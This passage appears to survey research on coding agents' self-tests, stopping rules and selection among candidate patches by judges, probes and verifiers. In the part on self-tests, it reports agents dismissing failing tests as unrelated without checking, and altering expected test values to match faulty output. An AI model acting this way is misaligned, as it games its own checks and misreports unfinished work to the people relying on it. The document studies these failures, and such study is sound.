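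A rule that could stop after any command would save 73–90%. For Qwen3.6 with mini-SWE-agent, it would save 75%, with 39 percentage points coming from stopping successful runs as soon as the patch is correct and 36 from abandoning the 30% of runs that never succeed. Abandoning those runs requires a reliable prediction of failure, which the monitors described earlier do not provide for strong coding agents.

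Step counts are a poor substitute for test results when deciding when to stop a run. Yang and colleagues also replayed a published rule that ends a run once it is longer than three quarters of the agent's usual runs. Under the original scoring, it saved 13–21% and lost 8–16 points. Submitting the unfinished patch at the cutoff reduced the loss to at most 4.3 points.

### Why one rule can help or hurt

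Stopping early changes the result only if the rule fires, the agent would have changed its patch afterwards, and the change would have made a wrong patch correct or a correct one wrong. Yang and colleagues express this as

$$\Delta Q = -r\,u\,\delta,$$

where $\Delta Q$ is the change in the success rate and $r$ is the share of runs in which the rule fires. Of those runs, $u$ is the share in which the patch later changes. The net repair $\delta$ is the share of those later changes that repair a wrong patch minus the share that break a correct one.

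With SWE-agent and Qwen3.6, the twice-passed rule fired in 88% of runs, the patch later changed in 40% of those, and the net repair was 0.08. The change in the success rate is therefore

$$-0.88 \times 0.40 \times 0.08 = -0.028,$$

a loss of 2.8 points. In terms of the 386 runs, the rule fired in about 340 and the agent later changed its patch in about 136. Those changes repaired about 11 more patches than they broke.

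DeepSeek-V4-Flash with mini-SWE-agent had a negative net repair. The first-pass rule fired in 41% of its runs, and the net repair was −0.20. The success rate rose by 1.7 points, which implies that the patch later changed in about 21% of the runs where the rule fired:

$$-0.41 \times 0.21 \times (-0.20) = +0.017.$$

Stopping at the first pass cut the cost by 19% and solved more tasks. But the gain in solved tasks was only about 4 of 229 runs, so it could be due to chance.

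Qwen3.6 behaved differently in the two agent programs mainly because of $u$. With mini-SWE-agent, the twice-passed rule lost only 0.3 points across all runs. Net repair was 0.07, similar to that with SWE-agent, but the agent later changed its patch in only 10% of the runs where the rule fired. With SWE-agent, Qwen3.6 took nearly twice as many steps, cost 2.6 times as much and solved more tasks, so some of the work after a passing test was useful. Waiting for four passes on the same patch in SWE-agent still saved 32–35% of the cost and lost at most 0.6 points.

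A developer can measure $r$, $u$ and the cost saving from ordinary runs, without hidden tests. If the agent almost never changes its patch after a pass, stopping there can do little harm. If it often does, the developer needs tests with known answers to find out whether the changes help. Using a $\delta$ measured on other agents is risky because even its sign can differ, as it did for DeepSeek.

### A passing self-test as a classifier

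A self-test can also serve as a classifier that labels a patch correct if the patch passes. Hidden tests failed in about 30% of the runs where the first-pass rule fired, so the precision of submission was about 70%. At that precision, submitting is better than aborting if the harm from a wrong submission is less than about 2.3 times the benefit of a correct one.

However, Qwen3.6 ended 66–75% of all its mini-SWE-agent runs with a correct patch, depending on the set of tasks. A patch that had passed a self-test was therefore about as likely to be correct as the agent's average final patch, so most of the 70% reflects the agent's general ability rather than information from the test.

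In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in ten newer agents, including ones that use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Each agent extended one feature of a program in several stages and never saw the hidden-test results. The agents met the new requirements in 52.7% of the stages that ended with a passing self-test, 45.2% of those that ended with a failing one, and 50.4% of all stages.

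These numbers imply that, excluding stages without a clear test result, the self-tests accepted about 86% of correct stages and 82% of wrong ones, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.52. The difference was also small when agents were compared only on the same stage: 52.9% of those with a passing self-test were correct, compared with 47.9% of those with a failing one. This difference may partly reflect that some agents are stronger than others.

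The gap between the precision of 52.7% and 70% comes from the success rates. When the previous stage was correct, about 71% of stages with a passing self-test were correct, compared with 70% of all stages that followed a correct one. Precision fell to 24.5% when the previous stage was wrong, because the agent was building on faulty code and rarely noticed.

Agents also ignored failing tests. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended with a failure, the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before its changes. It had checked this by running the same test on the old code in only 23 of those stages. Ignoring a failure can be right, as in the Django permissions issue, where the correct repair makes an old test fail. But running the test on the old code is an easy way to find out whether the failure is new.

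Yang and colleagues examined the first passing self-test in 893 runs and found that what it covered made some difference. When the agent had run the file or module that contains the hidden tests, 72% of the patches were correct, compared with 60% when it had run other tests from the repository or only a script of its own. They also tried a looser rule that counted any Python script finishing without an error as a pass. With Qwen3.6, submitting at the first such pass lost 8.7 points.

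A weak classifier can still be good enough for deciding when to stop. Among the mini-SWE-agent runs with a passing self-test, 25–34% had a wrong patch when the test passed, and only 2–6% had a wrong patch that the agent later repaired. Continuing would have cost more and left most of the wrong patches unrepaired. The low precision matters more for deciding whether to submit the patch at all, because about 30% of the submitted patches would be wrong.

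### Asking the agent whether it is done

Yang and colleagues also prompted Qwen3.6 to choose whether to submit at its first passing self-test. It chose to submit in only 6–7% of 439 cases, so following its choice changed the cost by less than 1%. When it chose to continue, the patch was already correct in 61–72% of cases. This is close to the 70% for all patches at this point, so choosing to continue was not a sign that the patch was wrong.

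This reluctance contrasts with the overconfidence of other agents when researchers asked them for a probability of success. The agent often ignored the question and issued its next test command, so its answers may reflect a habit of continuing to work more than a judgement about the patch. Telling the agent in its instructions to submit once the relevant tests passed saved only 8.4%.

A fresh copy of the model did somewhat better as a judge. It received the issue, the patch and the passing test, and the run stopped the first time it approved a patch. Counting test passes still worked better than either form of self-assessment. On the same runs, the twice-passed rule saved 20.8% of the cost, compared with 14.0% for the judge, and lost the same number of successes. The judge rejected 160 of the 272 patches that were already correct, so its recall was 41%.

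### Training an agent to stop

An agent can learn a stopping rule through further training, which Yang and colleagues call stop distillation. They applied the twice-passed rule to Qwen3.6's own runs on 115 tasks, which let them label examples without hidden tests. This produced 215 examples in which the agent should submit and 896 from earlier points in which it should do what it had originally done next. They trained the model on both kinds so that it would learn when to stop without changing how it worked before then.

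The trained agent worked without an external rule. Yang and colleagues repeated the training six times with different random seeds and tested each version on 256 other tasks. On average, the versions cut cost by 30.0% and lowered success by 1.2 points. Every version saved at least 28%, but the change in success ranged from a loss of 3.1 points to a gain of 1.2, so non-inferiority was again unproven.

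The average loss was 0.3 points on tasks from Django and SymPy, the two projects in the training data, and 3.3 points on tasks from other projects. The agent may therefore stop less reliably in unfamiliar code, but sampling noise is large. In one evaluation, the first trained version beat the base model by 1.6 points. With new random samples on the same tasks, it did 3.7 points worse.

Three control experiments examined where the saving came from:

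- Training on the same runs without any examples of stopping saved nothing, and the cost rose by 9%.
- When the researchers placed the stopping examples at random earlier commands, the agent learned to give up and solved only 2.2% of tasks.
- When the examples came at a typical time for stopping but not at a passing test, the agent solved 14.6 points fewer tasks than the properly trained one.

The agent had therefore learned to use the test result as a signal, not merely to finish sooner.

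Training also reproduced the rule's faults. With SWE-agent, the trained agent saved 56.9% and lost 3.2 points, the same loss as the rule on those tasks. Yang and colleagues then replaced the rule's labels with the first passing self-test at which the patch also passed the hidden tests. The agent trained on these labels lost more, 4.5 points. The hidden tests separate correct patches from wrong ones that look the same to the agent. Better labels could not teach it to tell them apart because its self-tests didn't contain the necessary evidence.

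### Why self-tests accept wrong patches

A patch and the agent's own test can share the same misreading of the issue, which *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) calls a common-mode failure. In the experiments in *TDD-Agent* (2026), most failures were cases where the code passed the agent's own tests but failed the repository's hidden ones, as would happen with a shared misreading.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) tested whether faulty code influences the tests that a model writes next. The study used the hardest-to-detect faults from programs that five models had written for short programming tasks. Tests written in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description alone.

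Tests written from the description alone detected more faults, even though they often reached the faulty behaviour less frequently. Neither the number of tests nor how much of the code they executed explained the difference. This suggests that the models that saw the code had copied its wrong results into their tests as the expected answers.

Shared mistakes are only part of the problem. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) examined 249 wrong programs that agents had submitted for engineering simulations. Language models classified the faults in the agents' checks, and one submission could have several.

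| Fault in the agent's checks | Share of wrong submissions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They cover too few situations | 73.1% | The agent tested a solver only on a perfect cube, and it failed on distorted shapes |
| They test only general properties | 70.3% | The agent treated a symmetric matrix as evidence that the whole calculation was right |
| They share an error with the program | 28.5% | The agent misread a material parameter in both the program and the test |
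| The agent adapts them to a wrong result | 12.0% | The agent replaced a correct expected value with one that matched its faulty output |
| The agent edits the program afterwards | 6.0% | The agent changed a formula after the tests had passed and did not run them again |
| They tolerate large errors | 4.4% | The permitted error was larger than the expected result, so an answer of zero would pass |

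Software tests have similar weaknesses. *SWE Atlas* (2026) describes a test that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes email. The test checked that the function returned 0 and left the mailbox unchanged, so it still passed when the researchers replaced the function's body with `return 0`.

In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) found a wrong patch that passed even the benchmark's own test. The patch was for a Django issue in which calling `flush()` on an output object did not flush the underlying stream. One agent's patch flushed the stream after every write but left `flush()` itself broken. The test writes some text, calls `flush()`, writes again and checks only that a flush has happened at some point, so the writes alone were enough to pass it. The patch also caused a new error with streams that have no `flush()` method.

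### Better tests

If seeing the code misleads the test writer, an agent could write its tests from the specification alone. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured how well this works by running such tests on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs for the same request.

| Model that wrote the tests | Correct program accepted | Wrong programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 56% | 87% |
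| Kimi K3 | 36% | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 | 30% | 49% |
| GLM-5.2 | 42% | 17% |

For all four models, the tests rejected the correct program in at least 44% of cases, perhaps because they assumed details that the specification left open. The low figures in the last column don't necessarily mean the tests are good, since a suite that rejects everything also rejects wrong programs. The figures for wrong programs come from only 7 to 20 repositories per model and are very uncertain. The results still show that hiding the code does not by itself produce a reliable check.

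The choice of test inputs can matter more than which model writes the test. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that needed repair after the software they ran on was upgraded. Tests with typical inputs accepted 41% of all possible wrong repairs. Adding one input aimed at the change described in the release notes reduced this to 6.5%. Tests written by the model that made the repair were no worse than tests from a different model, and the strongest model wrote the best tests.

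That result depends on having an old program that gives correct answers, which an agent fixing a bug usually lacks. The expected answers came from running that program on the old software, so a misreading could affect only the choice of inputs. When the old program is wrong, the agent also has to work out the right answer. The extra input also helped less when GPT-5.6 Luna wrote whole programs instead of choosing from prepared repairs: the share of wrong programs accepted fell only from 71% to 48%.

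Hamdi and colleagues split the work between two agents. One wrote the program, and the other tested it against the specification without seeing the source code. With GPT-6 Astra as the programmer and Claude Fable 5.1 as the tester, the estimated chance that three attempts at the same task would all succeed was 88.8%. It was 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each worked alone and wrote the program in one pass without running it. They did not test either model alone with the ability to run code, so some of the improvement may come from running and revising the program rather than from using two agents.

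In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model to write tests that reject wrong patches. For each training issue, they created faulty variants of the agent's patch and rewarded the individual checks that caught them. They also penalized tests that rejected a correct patch. On a fixed collection of patches, the precision of the model's tests rose from 26.8% to 41.7%, and the share of wrong patches they accepted fell by more than half. These figures are not comparable with the 70% above, because the share of correct patches may differ.

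Mohsin and colleagues also used a simpler safeguard that requires no training. They ran each new test on the repository with and without the patch and gave no credit to a test that passed both times. Such a test may show that the patch has not broken anything, but it is no evidence that the patch fixed the issue.

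## Experiments on choosing among candidates without an external verifier

Drawing more candidates raises coverage faster than it improves what the agent submits. In *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) measured both effects on GSM-Plus, a set of school mathematics questions. One small language model answered each of 1,319 questions eight times, and another small model judged the answers. The next table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly with each selection method.

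| Answers per question | Judge scores each answer | Majority vote | Judge compares pairs | Perfect choice (coverage) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.0 | 49.6 | 60.2 | 63.6 |
| 4 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 69.7 | 75.0 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 66.9 | 75.5 | 83.6 |

Going from two answers to eight raises coverage by 20 points, but the judge that scores each answer separately gains only 6. A useful measure of a selector is how much of the gap between random and perfect choice it closes:

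$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{selector} - \text{random choice}}{\text{perfect choice} - \text{random choice}}.$$

Random choice gets 49.1% here, regardless of the number of answers. With eight answers, comparing pairs closes 77% of the gap, voting closes 52%, and scoring each answer separately closes 40%. A selector that does worse than random choice closes a negative share of the gap.

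### Token probabilities

The cheapest evidence is the set of probabilities that a model computes anyway as it writes. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measure how far these probabilities are from uniform and average the result over the whole response. For a response of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, self-certainty is

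$$-\frac{1}{TV}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{V}\log\left(V\,p_{ij}\right),$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. With a vocabulary of only four tokens, equal probabilities would score 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% would score 0.43, and probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% would score 2.08.

Older measures use only the probability of each token the model wrote. Kang and colleagues found that these measures often gave high scores to responses that never reached an answer, for example because the model had started repeating itself. Self-certainty gave such responses low scores.

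They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of mathematics problems and on CRUXEval-O, where the task is to predict a program's output. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with 32 responses per question on LiveBench-Math and 64 on the other three.

| Benchmark | First answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 17.7 | 22.0 | 26.3 | 26.7 |
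| GSM8K | 82.1 | 88.9 | 91.0 | 91.0 |
| MATH | 49.1 | 56.7 | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| CRUXEval-O | 42.9 | 45.8 | 50.4 | 50.9 |

Choosing by self-certainty scores higher than taking the first answer but lower than ordinary voting on all four benchmarks. The weighted vote combines the two methods by ranking the $n$ responses by self-certainty and adding $(n-r+1)^p$ votes to the answer given by the response with rank $r$. With $p=0$ this is ordinary voting, and with a very large $p$ the top-ranked response alone determines the result. The last column uses $p=1.2$, which had the best average of the four values tried, and gains at most 0.7 points over ordinary voting.

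Averaging the self-certainty of all responses that gave the same answer did much worse. Kang and colleagues found that accuracy on MATH with this method fell from 46.9% with eight responses to 32.9% with 64. Under averaging, a wrong answer that appears once, in an unusually confident response, can beat an answer that appears thirty times. This is the same problem as the single overrated patch in the earlier example, and it also gets worse with more candidates.

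Self-certainty is more useful where voting doesn't work, such as when every candidate program has different text. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing by self-certainty beat generating a single response from the most probable token at each step, for both models tested. But the score comes from the same probabilities that produced the answer, so a confident mistake will score well.

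### A probe that recognises questions better than answers

A model's activations contain more information than its output probabilities. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, trained a probe on the activations just before a model writes its final answer. They trained it on 10,000 factual questions from TriviaQA and tested it on other TriviaQA questions and three further question sets.

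The probe scored well on the usual measures but was much weaker at ranking answers to the same question. With Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, its pooled AUROC was 0.948 and its calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.825 and 0.178 for the model's stated confidence. Its within-question AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen3-14B and 0.637 for Ministral-3-8B. Ranking answers by how often they appeared among the samples worked just as well.

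Xi and colleagues then drew 32 answers per question and chose the one with the highest probe score. The table shows the percentage correct for Qwen3-14B. The random-choice column shows the model's average accuracy on a separate set of ten answers per question.

| Question set | Random choice | Probe | Majority vote | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9 | 77.8 | 77.1 | 87.9 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7 | 31.5 | 30.6 | 44.7 |
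| NQ-open | 44.0 | 45.8 | 49.2 | 69.5 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 24.6 |

The probe closed between 4% and 33% of the gap, and voting between 6% and 28%. With Ministral, voting did better than the probe on three of the four sets. On TriviaQA, sampling 32 answers instead of 16 raised Qwen's coverage from 86.0% to 87.9%, but the accuracy of the probe's choices stayed at 77.8%.

Xi and colleagues concluded that the probe is better for estimating confidence than for selecting answers, and used its scores to train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In one version, they labeled each training answer with its own probe score, and in another with the average score of all answers to the same question. On new question sets, training on the averages gave a slightly lower calibration error (0.099 instead of 0.113). This fits the low within-question AUROC, because the score differences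 that averaging removes are weak predictors of which answer is right.

### Judges that score and judges that compare

The judge can be a different model from the one that wrote the candidates. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) used GPT-5 to score responses by Llama models from 0 to 100, with four responses for each of 5,000 prompts. The prompts came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, and the dataset included a reference score for each response's quality.

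Across all responses, the judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many developers would accept. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27. Choosing by the judge's scores closed only 21.0% of the gap. It found the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random choice.

Most of the overall agreement between the judge's scores and the reference scores came from differences between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% in the reference scores. A judge can therefore achieve high overall agreement by recognising which prompts tend to get good responses, just as a predictor of task difficulty can have a high pooled AUROC.

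Ties also made the choice harder. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both responses the same score in 66.5% of pairs. The highest score was almost never unique, so a random tie-break usually decided the final choice. In an example from Landesberg, four responses have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If all four tie, a random choice among them has an expected quality of 0.74, even though the judge's scores may still distinguish easy prompts from hard ones well.

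Landesberg next asked the same judge which of two responses was better, for 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% of pairs to 3.9%, and the share of the gap closed rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. On pairs where the separate scores had tied although one response was better, direct comparison was 78.5% accurate.

The 61.2% figure is probably too optimistic for ordinary use, because about 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad response and choosing between two responses is easier than among four. In stricter tests with four responses, comparisons did not always help. GPT-5 also comes from a different developer than the Llama models, so independence from the generator does not by itself make a judge a good selector.

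Combining a judge with voting can also be more accurate than using either alone. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash ranked sets of eight of its own answers to 16,278 multiple-choice questions. Random choice was right 42.5% of the time, voting 63.8% and the judge's first choice 69.0%. Weighting the vote by the judge's ranking, a method similar to weighting it by self-certainty, raised accuracy to 70.8–71.0%. This was about 7 points better than ordinary voting, whereas self-certainty added less than one point in the experiments by Kang and colleagues. The two studies used different models and questions, however.

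The judge helped most when correct answers were present but outnumbered. When more than 62.5% of the model's answers to a question were correct, using the judge's pick did 3.2 points worse than voting. The judge beat voting by 13.5 points when there were two answers to choose from, but no longer did by 16 answers.

Where correct answers were rarest, the judge ranked wrong answers above correct ones more often than not. Ji and colleagues also found that the judge's AUROC on a set of hard cases was 0.68 when each answer came with its own reasoning, but 0.48 when they attached the reasoning to the wrong answers. This suggests that the judge checks whether the reasoning supports the answer, a test that a consistent argument from a false premise would also pass.

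### Selection by generated tests

Coding agents can run their candidates, so early selection methods relied on tests. In *CodeMonkeys* (January 2025), Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write ten patches for each SWE-bench Verified task, with a test script for each patch. They ran every script on every patch and compared several ways of choosing a patch.

| Selector | Tasks solved | Share of the gap closed |
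|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.8% | 0% |
| Claude reads all ten patches and picks one | 52.0% | 26% |
| The patch that passes the most scripts | 53.0% | 30% |
| Claude picks from the three that pass the most scripts | 55.6% | 41% |
| The same, but Claude can write and run new tests | 57.4% | 48% |
| Perfect choice | 69.8% | 100% |

In the best method, Claude writes tests that target the differences between the three remaining patches. The original scripts were less suited to this because Claude had written each one to check a single patch. Selection accounted for only about 6% of the total cost of roughly $2,300.

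The same model wrote the patches and tests and chose among the patches, so one misreading of an issue could affect all three steps. Ehrlich and colleagues also applied their selector to five patches per task from five different systems. The selected patches solved 66.2% of tasks, more than the best single system (62.8%). But random choice would have solved 60.9% and perfect choice 80.8%, so the selector closed only 27% of the gap between the two. Combining patches from different systems raised coverage but did not make the correct patch easier to identify.

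### Judging the whole run

A judge can also assess an agent's run by reading it, without executing anything. *FunDM* (Panchal, 2026) tested this on CoderForge, a collection of recorded coding runs with known test results. Qwen3-Coder-480B had attempted each of 100 tasks about eight times. The judge, the much smaller Qwen3-8B, read the task and the last part of each run, then estimated the probability that the final changes would pass the hidden tests.

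Submitting the run to which the judge gave the highest probability solved 74 tasks. Random choice would solve 54.9 on average and perfect choice would solve all 100, so the judge closed 42% of the gap. Its within-task AUROC was 0.760, compared with about 0.50 for early monitors on other runs by the same Qwen3-Coder model, even after twenty turns. The tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that much of the evidence appears only towards the end of a run.

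Results also depend on what the judge assesses. Panchal compared the judge with a model that scores how well each action fits the preceding text and averages these scores over the run. Selecting with that model solved 44 tasks, fewer than random choice, and about 58 after further training on coding runs. An agent can take sensible-looking steps and still produce a wrong patch.

Panchal also trained two small networks to reproduce the judge's probabilities using only the first 24 of the model's 36 layers. The runs they chose solved 74.4 and 74.6 tasks on average, close to the judge's total, although the networks chose a different run from the judge on 60 to 69 of the 100 tasks. The true difference between the networks and the judge could plausibly be as large as 8 tasks in either direction.

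Every task in this test had at least one successful and one failed run, so the gain is larger than it would be on a whole benchmark. In the SWE-rebench collection described earlier, 28% of tasks had both outcomes. A 19-point gain on those tasks alone would raise the overall success rate by about 5 points.

### Critics and tournaments

In May 2026, Sunkaraneni and colleagues got much closer to a perfect choice on SWE-bench Verified, with a small model that judged its own patches. GPT-5.4 nano attempted each task eight times, and the selection then had three steps:

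1. The model reads each patch five times as a critic and votes on whether it resolves the issue. Any patch without a single yes vote drops out.
2. The model compares every remaining pair of patches, in both orders. A patch wins a comparison only if the model prefers it in both, which guards against a preference for whichever patch comes first.
3. The agent submits the patch that wins against the most others.

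The selector, using both comparisons and critics, solved 76.4% of tasks. Choosing a patch at random from the same set would have solved 68.4%, and perfect choice 79.0%, so the selector closed 75% of the gap. The paper's own figure of 78.3% starts from a separate run that solved 67.0%. Most of the gain came from the comparisons, which reached 75.8% without critics. Requiring all five critics to approve a patch lowered the result to 76.0%, because this stricter filter also discarded some correct patches.

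Repeating the comparisons soon stopped helping. The eight attempts cost $0.90 per task. The selected patches solved 75.5% of tasks with one comparison per pair in each order, which added $0.07; 76.2% with three, which added about $0.20; and 75.9% with fifteen, which added $0.96. Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove that repetition drives selection errors toward zero if the judge prefers the correct patch more than half the time in every pair of a correct and a wrong patch. The flat results suggest that the judge consistently prefers the wrong patch in some pairs, which more votes can't correct.

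The same kind of tournament, with three votes per comparison and no critics, was less successful on patches from other models.

| Model that wrote the patches | Random choice | Tournament | Perfect choice | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.4% | 75.7% | 79.0% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 53.8% | 67.1% | 76.6% | 58% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.4% | 72.3% | 79.2% | 46% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0% | 61.0% | 74.8% | 27% |

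For Gemma, submitting the shortest patch solved 62.8% of tasks, more than the tournament did. But the same rule solved only 29.4% with patches from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, far fewer than random choice, so patch length is not a reliable substitute for a judge.

A separate test used Qwen3.6-27B to judge its own patches. As a critic, it accepted 94% of correct patches and 96% of wrong ones, so its verdicts were useless. When it compared patches given only the issue, it did slightly better than chance, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.54. Access to the repository raised the AUROC to 0.59 and the share of solved tasks from 67.0% to 69.6%. The paper reports that the share of the gap closed rose from 24% to 40%, but those figures imply a starting point of about 63%. The table gives 66.4%, which would make the shares about 5% and 25%. Either way, the judge chose better because it had more information about the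 same patches.

A tournament can also make results worse if the judge prefers the wrong quality. In CommonGen, where a model must include certain concepts in a text, a similar procedure lowered the success rate from 80.5% to 73.0%.

### Two selectors with the same success rate

The success rate of best-of-n is a poor measure of how well a selector scores the candidates it doesn't choose. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two trained verifiers, models that read a coding run and estimate the probability that it succeeded. Choosing among runs on SWE-bench Verified with verifier A raised the share of solved tasks by 4.7 points, and doing so with verifier B raised it by 4.5. But A had a higher pooled AUROC than B (0.764 against 0.669) and a lower calibration error (0.077 against 0.210).

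The difference mattered when Shum and colleagues used the verifiers' scores as rewards to train an agent. The agent improved steadily with A's scores, but training collapsed with B's. Giving lower scores to runs at harder tasks could by itself explain A's better pooled AUROC, but it would not have helped in training, because the method compares each run with other runs at the same task. A probably also ranked attempts at the same task better, with the improvement among attempts below the top one, where ranking doesn't affect selection. The verifiers' training data also differed. B was trained only on runs by Claude, so it may have scored another model's runs less accurately.

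Calibration and selection were only weakly connected across other versions of the verifier. Five versions trained on different proportions of successful and failed runs had calibration errors between 0.121 and 0.541 on runs by Qwen3-Coder-Max. When each version chose among 32 runs per task, the chosen runs solved between 69.4% and 71.8% of tasks. The version with the highest solve rate had a calibration error of 0.299.

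The final version, SWE-RM, was trained on about 100,000 runs. It raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6% and the smaller Qwen3-Coder-Flash's from 51.6% to 62.0%. Four older selectors, two of which used generated tests, reached only 65.0–67.6% on the Max model's runs, about the same as a single run. SWE-RM does better partly because it can process long runs. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of runs and solved 67.4% of tasks, compared with 74.4% with a 256,000-token limit.

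Verifiers trained on fewer than 5,000 runs sometimes did worse as the number of candidates grew, because a single wrong run with a very high score was enough to make the final selection wrong.

### When every candidate is wrong

A selector that always submits something cannot help on tasks where all the candidates are wrong. With eight patches per task from GPT-5.4 nano, 118 of the 500 submissions were wrong. In about 105 of those cases, none of the eight patches was correct, so better ranking could have corrected only about 13. If a wrong submission does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, submitting all 500 patches is worse than submitting none, even though 76.4% are correct.

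The next table compares the selectors on this point, along with their relation to the model that wrote the candidates.

| Selector | Relation to the generator | Share of the gap closed | Can it reject every candidate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | The generator's own probabilities | Unknown without coverage | Only with an added cutoff |
| Activation probe | Trained on the generator's activations | 4–33% | Yes, its score is an estimated probability |
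| GPT-5 scoring Llama responses | Different developer | 21% | Scores allow a cutoff, comparisons don't |
| CodeMonkeys | Same model | 48% | No, it always picks a patch |
| CoderForge judge | Smaller model from the same family | 42% | In principle, but every test task had a correct run |
| Patch critics and tournament | Same model | 75% | No, if all fail the filter it takes the best-scored |
| SWE-RM | Same family, trained on test results | Unknown without coverage | Yes, with a cutoff |

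A model judging its own patches closed the largest share of the gap in the table, while the most independent selector closed one of the smaller shares. The tasks differ too much to conclude that independence is unimportant, especially since judges tend to make the same mistakes as related models. But a selector also needs evidence that distinguishes the candidates, and a different model doesn't necessarily have more of it.

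Verifiers A and B are equally good at selection, but A would be a better choice for a user who wants to avoid wrong patches, because rejecting every candidate requires a reliable score cutoff. In a sample of eight tasks, A's scores for successful and failed runs were far enough apart to set a cutoff, while B's overlapped.

Shum and colleagues measured calibration over all runs, but the agent submits only the run with the highest score, so even a well-calibrated verifier needs a separate check on top-scored runs. Suppose that 5% of wrong patches score above the cutoff and that the errors are independent. If every patch for a task is wrong, the chance that at least one scores above the cutoff is 34% with eight candidates and 81% with 32. A developer should therefore set the cutoff using the top-scored patches from past tasks, with the same number of candidates per task as the agent will draw.

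## Systems that decide how many candidates to draw

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers fixed the number of candidates in advance. Optimal stopping theory suggests that an agent can save compute by drawing another candidate only when the ones it has are not good enough. Several systems from 2026 use the model's own confidence to decide when to draw another candidate or when to call a judge.

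### Two thresholds on each patch

Guo, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EET*, added early stopping to three coding agents. Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps, normally draws four patches per issue. Trae Agent draws three and mini-SWE-agent only one. EET works as follows:

1. The agent attempts 207 tasks from SWE-bench Lite that are not in SWE-bench Verified. For each task it solves, a model writes a short record of the issue, the main steps and the reasons to trust the patch. EET keeps no records of failures.
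2. For a new issue, EET retrieves the record with the most similar description, if any is similar enough, and shows it to the agent.
3. During a run, the agent rates its confidence from 0 to 100 after each edit and each test. A rating above 90 ends the run.
4. After each finished patch, the model rates the patch's chance of success. If the rating is above 90 or below 40, the agent draws no more patches. Otherwise it draws another, up to its usual limit.
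5. The agent's ordinary selector chooses among the patches drawn so far.

Agentless uses only the rules for finished patches, and mini-SWE-agent uses only the rule for ending a run. The next table shows the results on SWE-bench Verified.

| Agent and model | Solved without EET | Solved with EET | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless, GPT-5-mini | 33.2% | 41.0% | −55% |
| Agentless, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 42.6% | 49.8% | −32% |
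| mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5-mini | 55.6% | 56.6% | −19% |
| mini-SWE-agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4% | 67.0% | −19% |
| Trae Agent, GPT-5-mini | 66.2% | 66.2% | −28% |
| Trae Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.2% | 70.0% | −37% |

These savings exclude the cost of building the records. For Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini, the records cost $22.50 and EET saved $45.61 on 500 tasks, so the savings cover that cost after about 250 tasks. EET saves less with mini-SWE-agent, where covering the cost takes more than 1,000 tasks.

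With GPT-5-mini and EET, Agentless drew an average of 2.0 patches on the issues it solved and 2.7 on the others, about 40% fewer than without EET. The paper also reports that EET stopped early on only 14% of issues in this setting, which could remove at most 11% of the patches. The two results are inconsistent, and the patch counts agree better with the measured savings.

Guo and colleagues tested the records and the stopping rules separately on Trae Agent with GPT-5-mini.

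| Version | Change in tasks solved | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Records without early stopping | +0.4 points | +3% |
| Early stopping without records | −10.4 points | −59% |
| Both | 0.0 points | −28% |

All of the savings came from stopping, but without the records the agent stopped far too soon. It saved about $95 and solved 52 fewer tasks. That is $1.83 saved per lost task, a bad trade if a repair is worth $20. The experiment does not show whether the records made the ratings more accurate or only lower. If they only lowered the ratings, a stricter threshold would have had a similar effect at no extra cost.

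EET's gain of 7 to 8 points probably comes from selection, because EET does not change how Agentless writes its patches. When the first patch gets a high rating, the agent submits it, so a weak selector cannot replace it with a worse one.

### When the rating is too high

Most of the ratings are too high, although Guo and colleagues describe them as well calibrated. Patches with higher ratings do pass the hidden tests more often.

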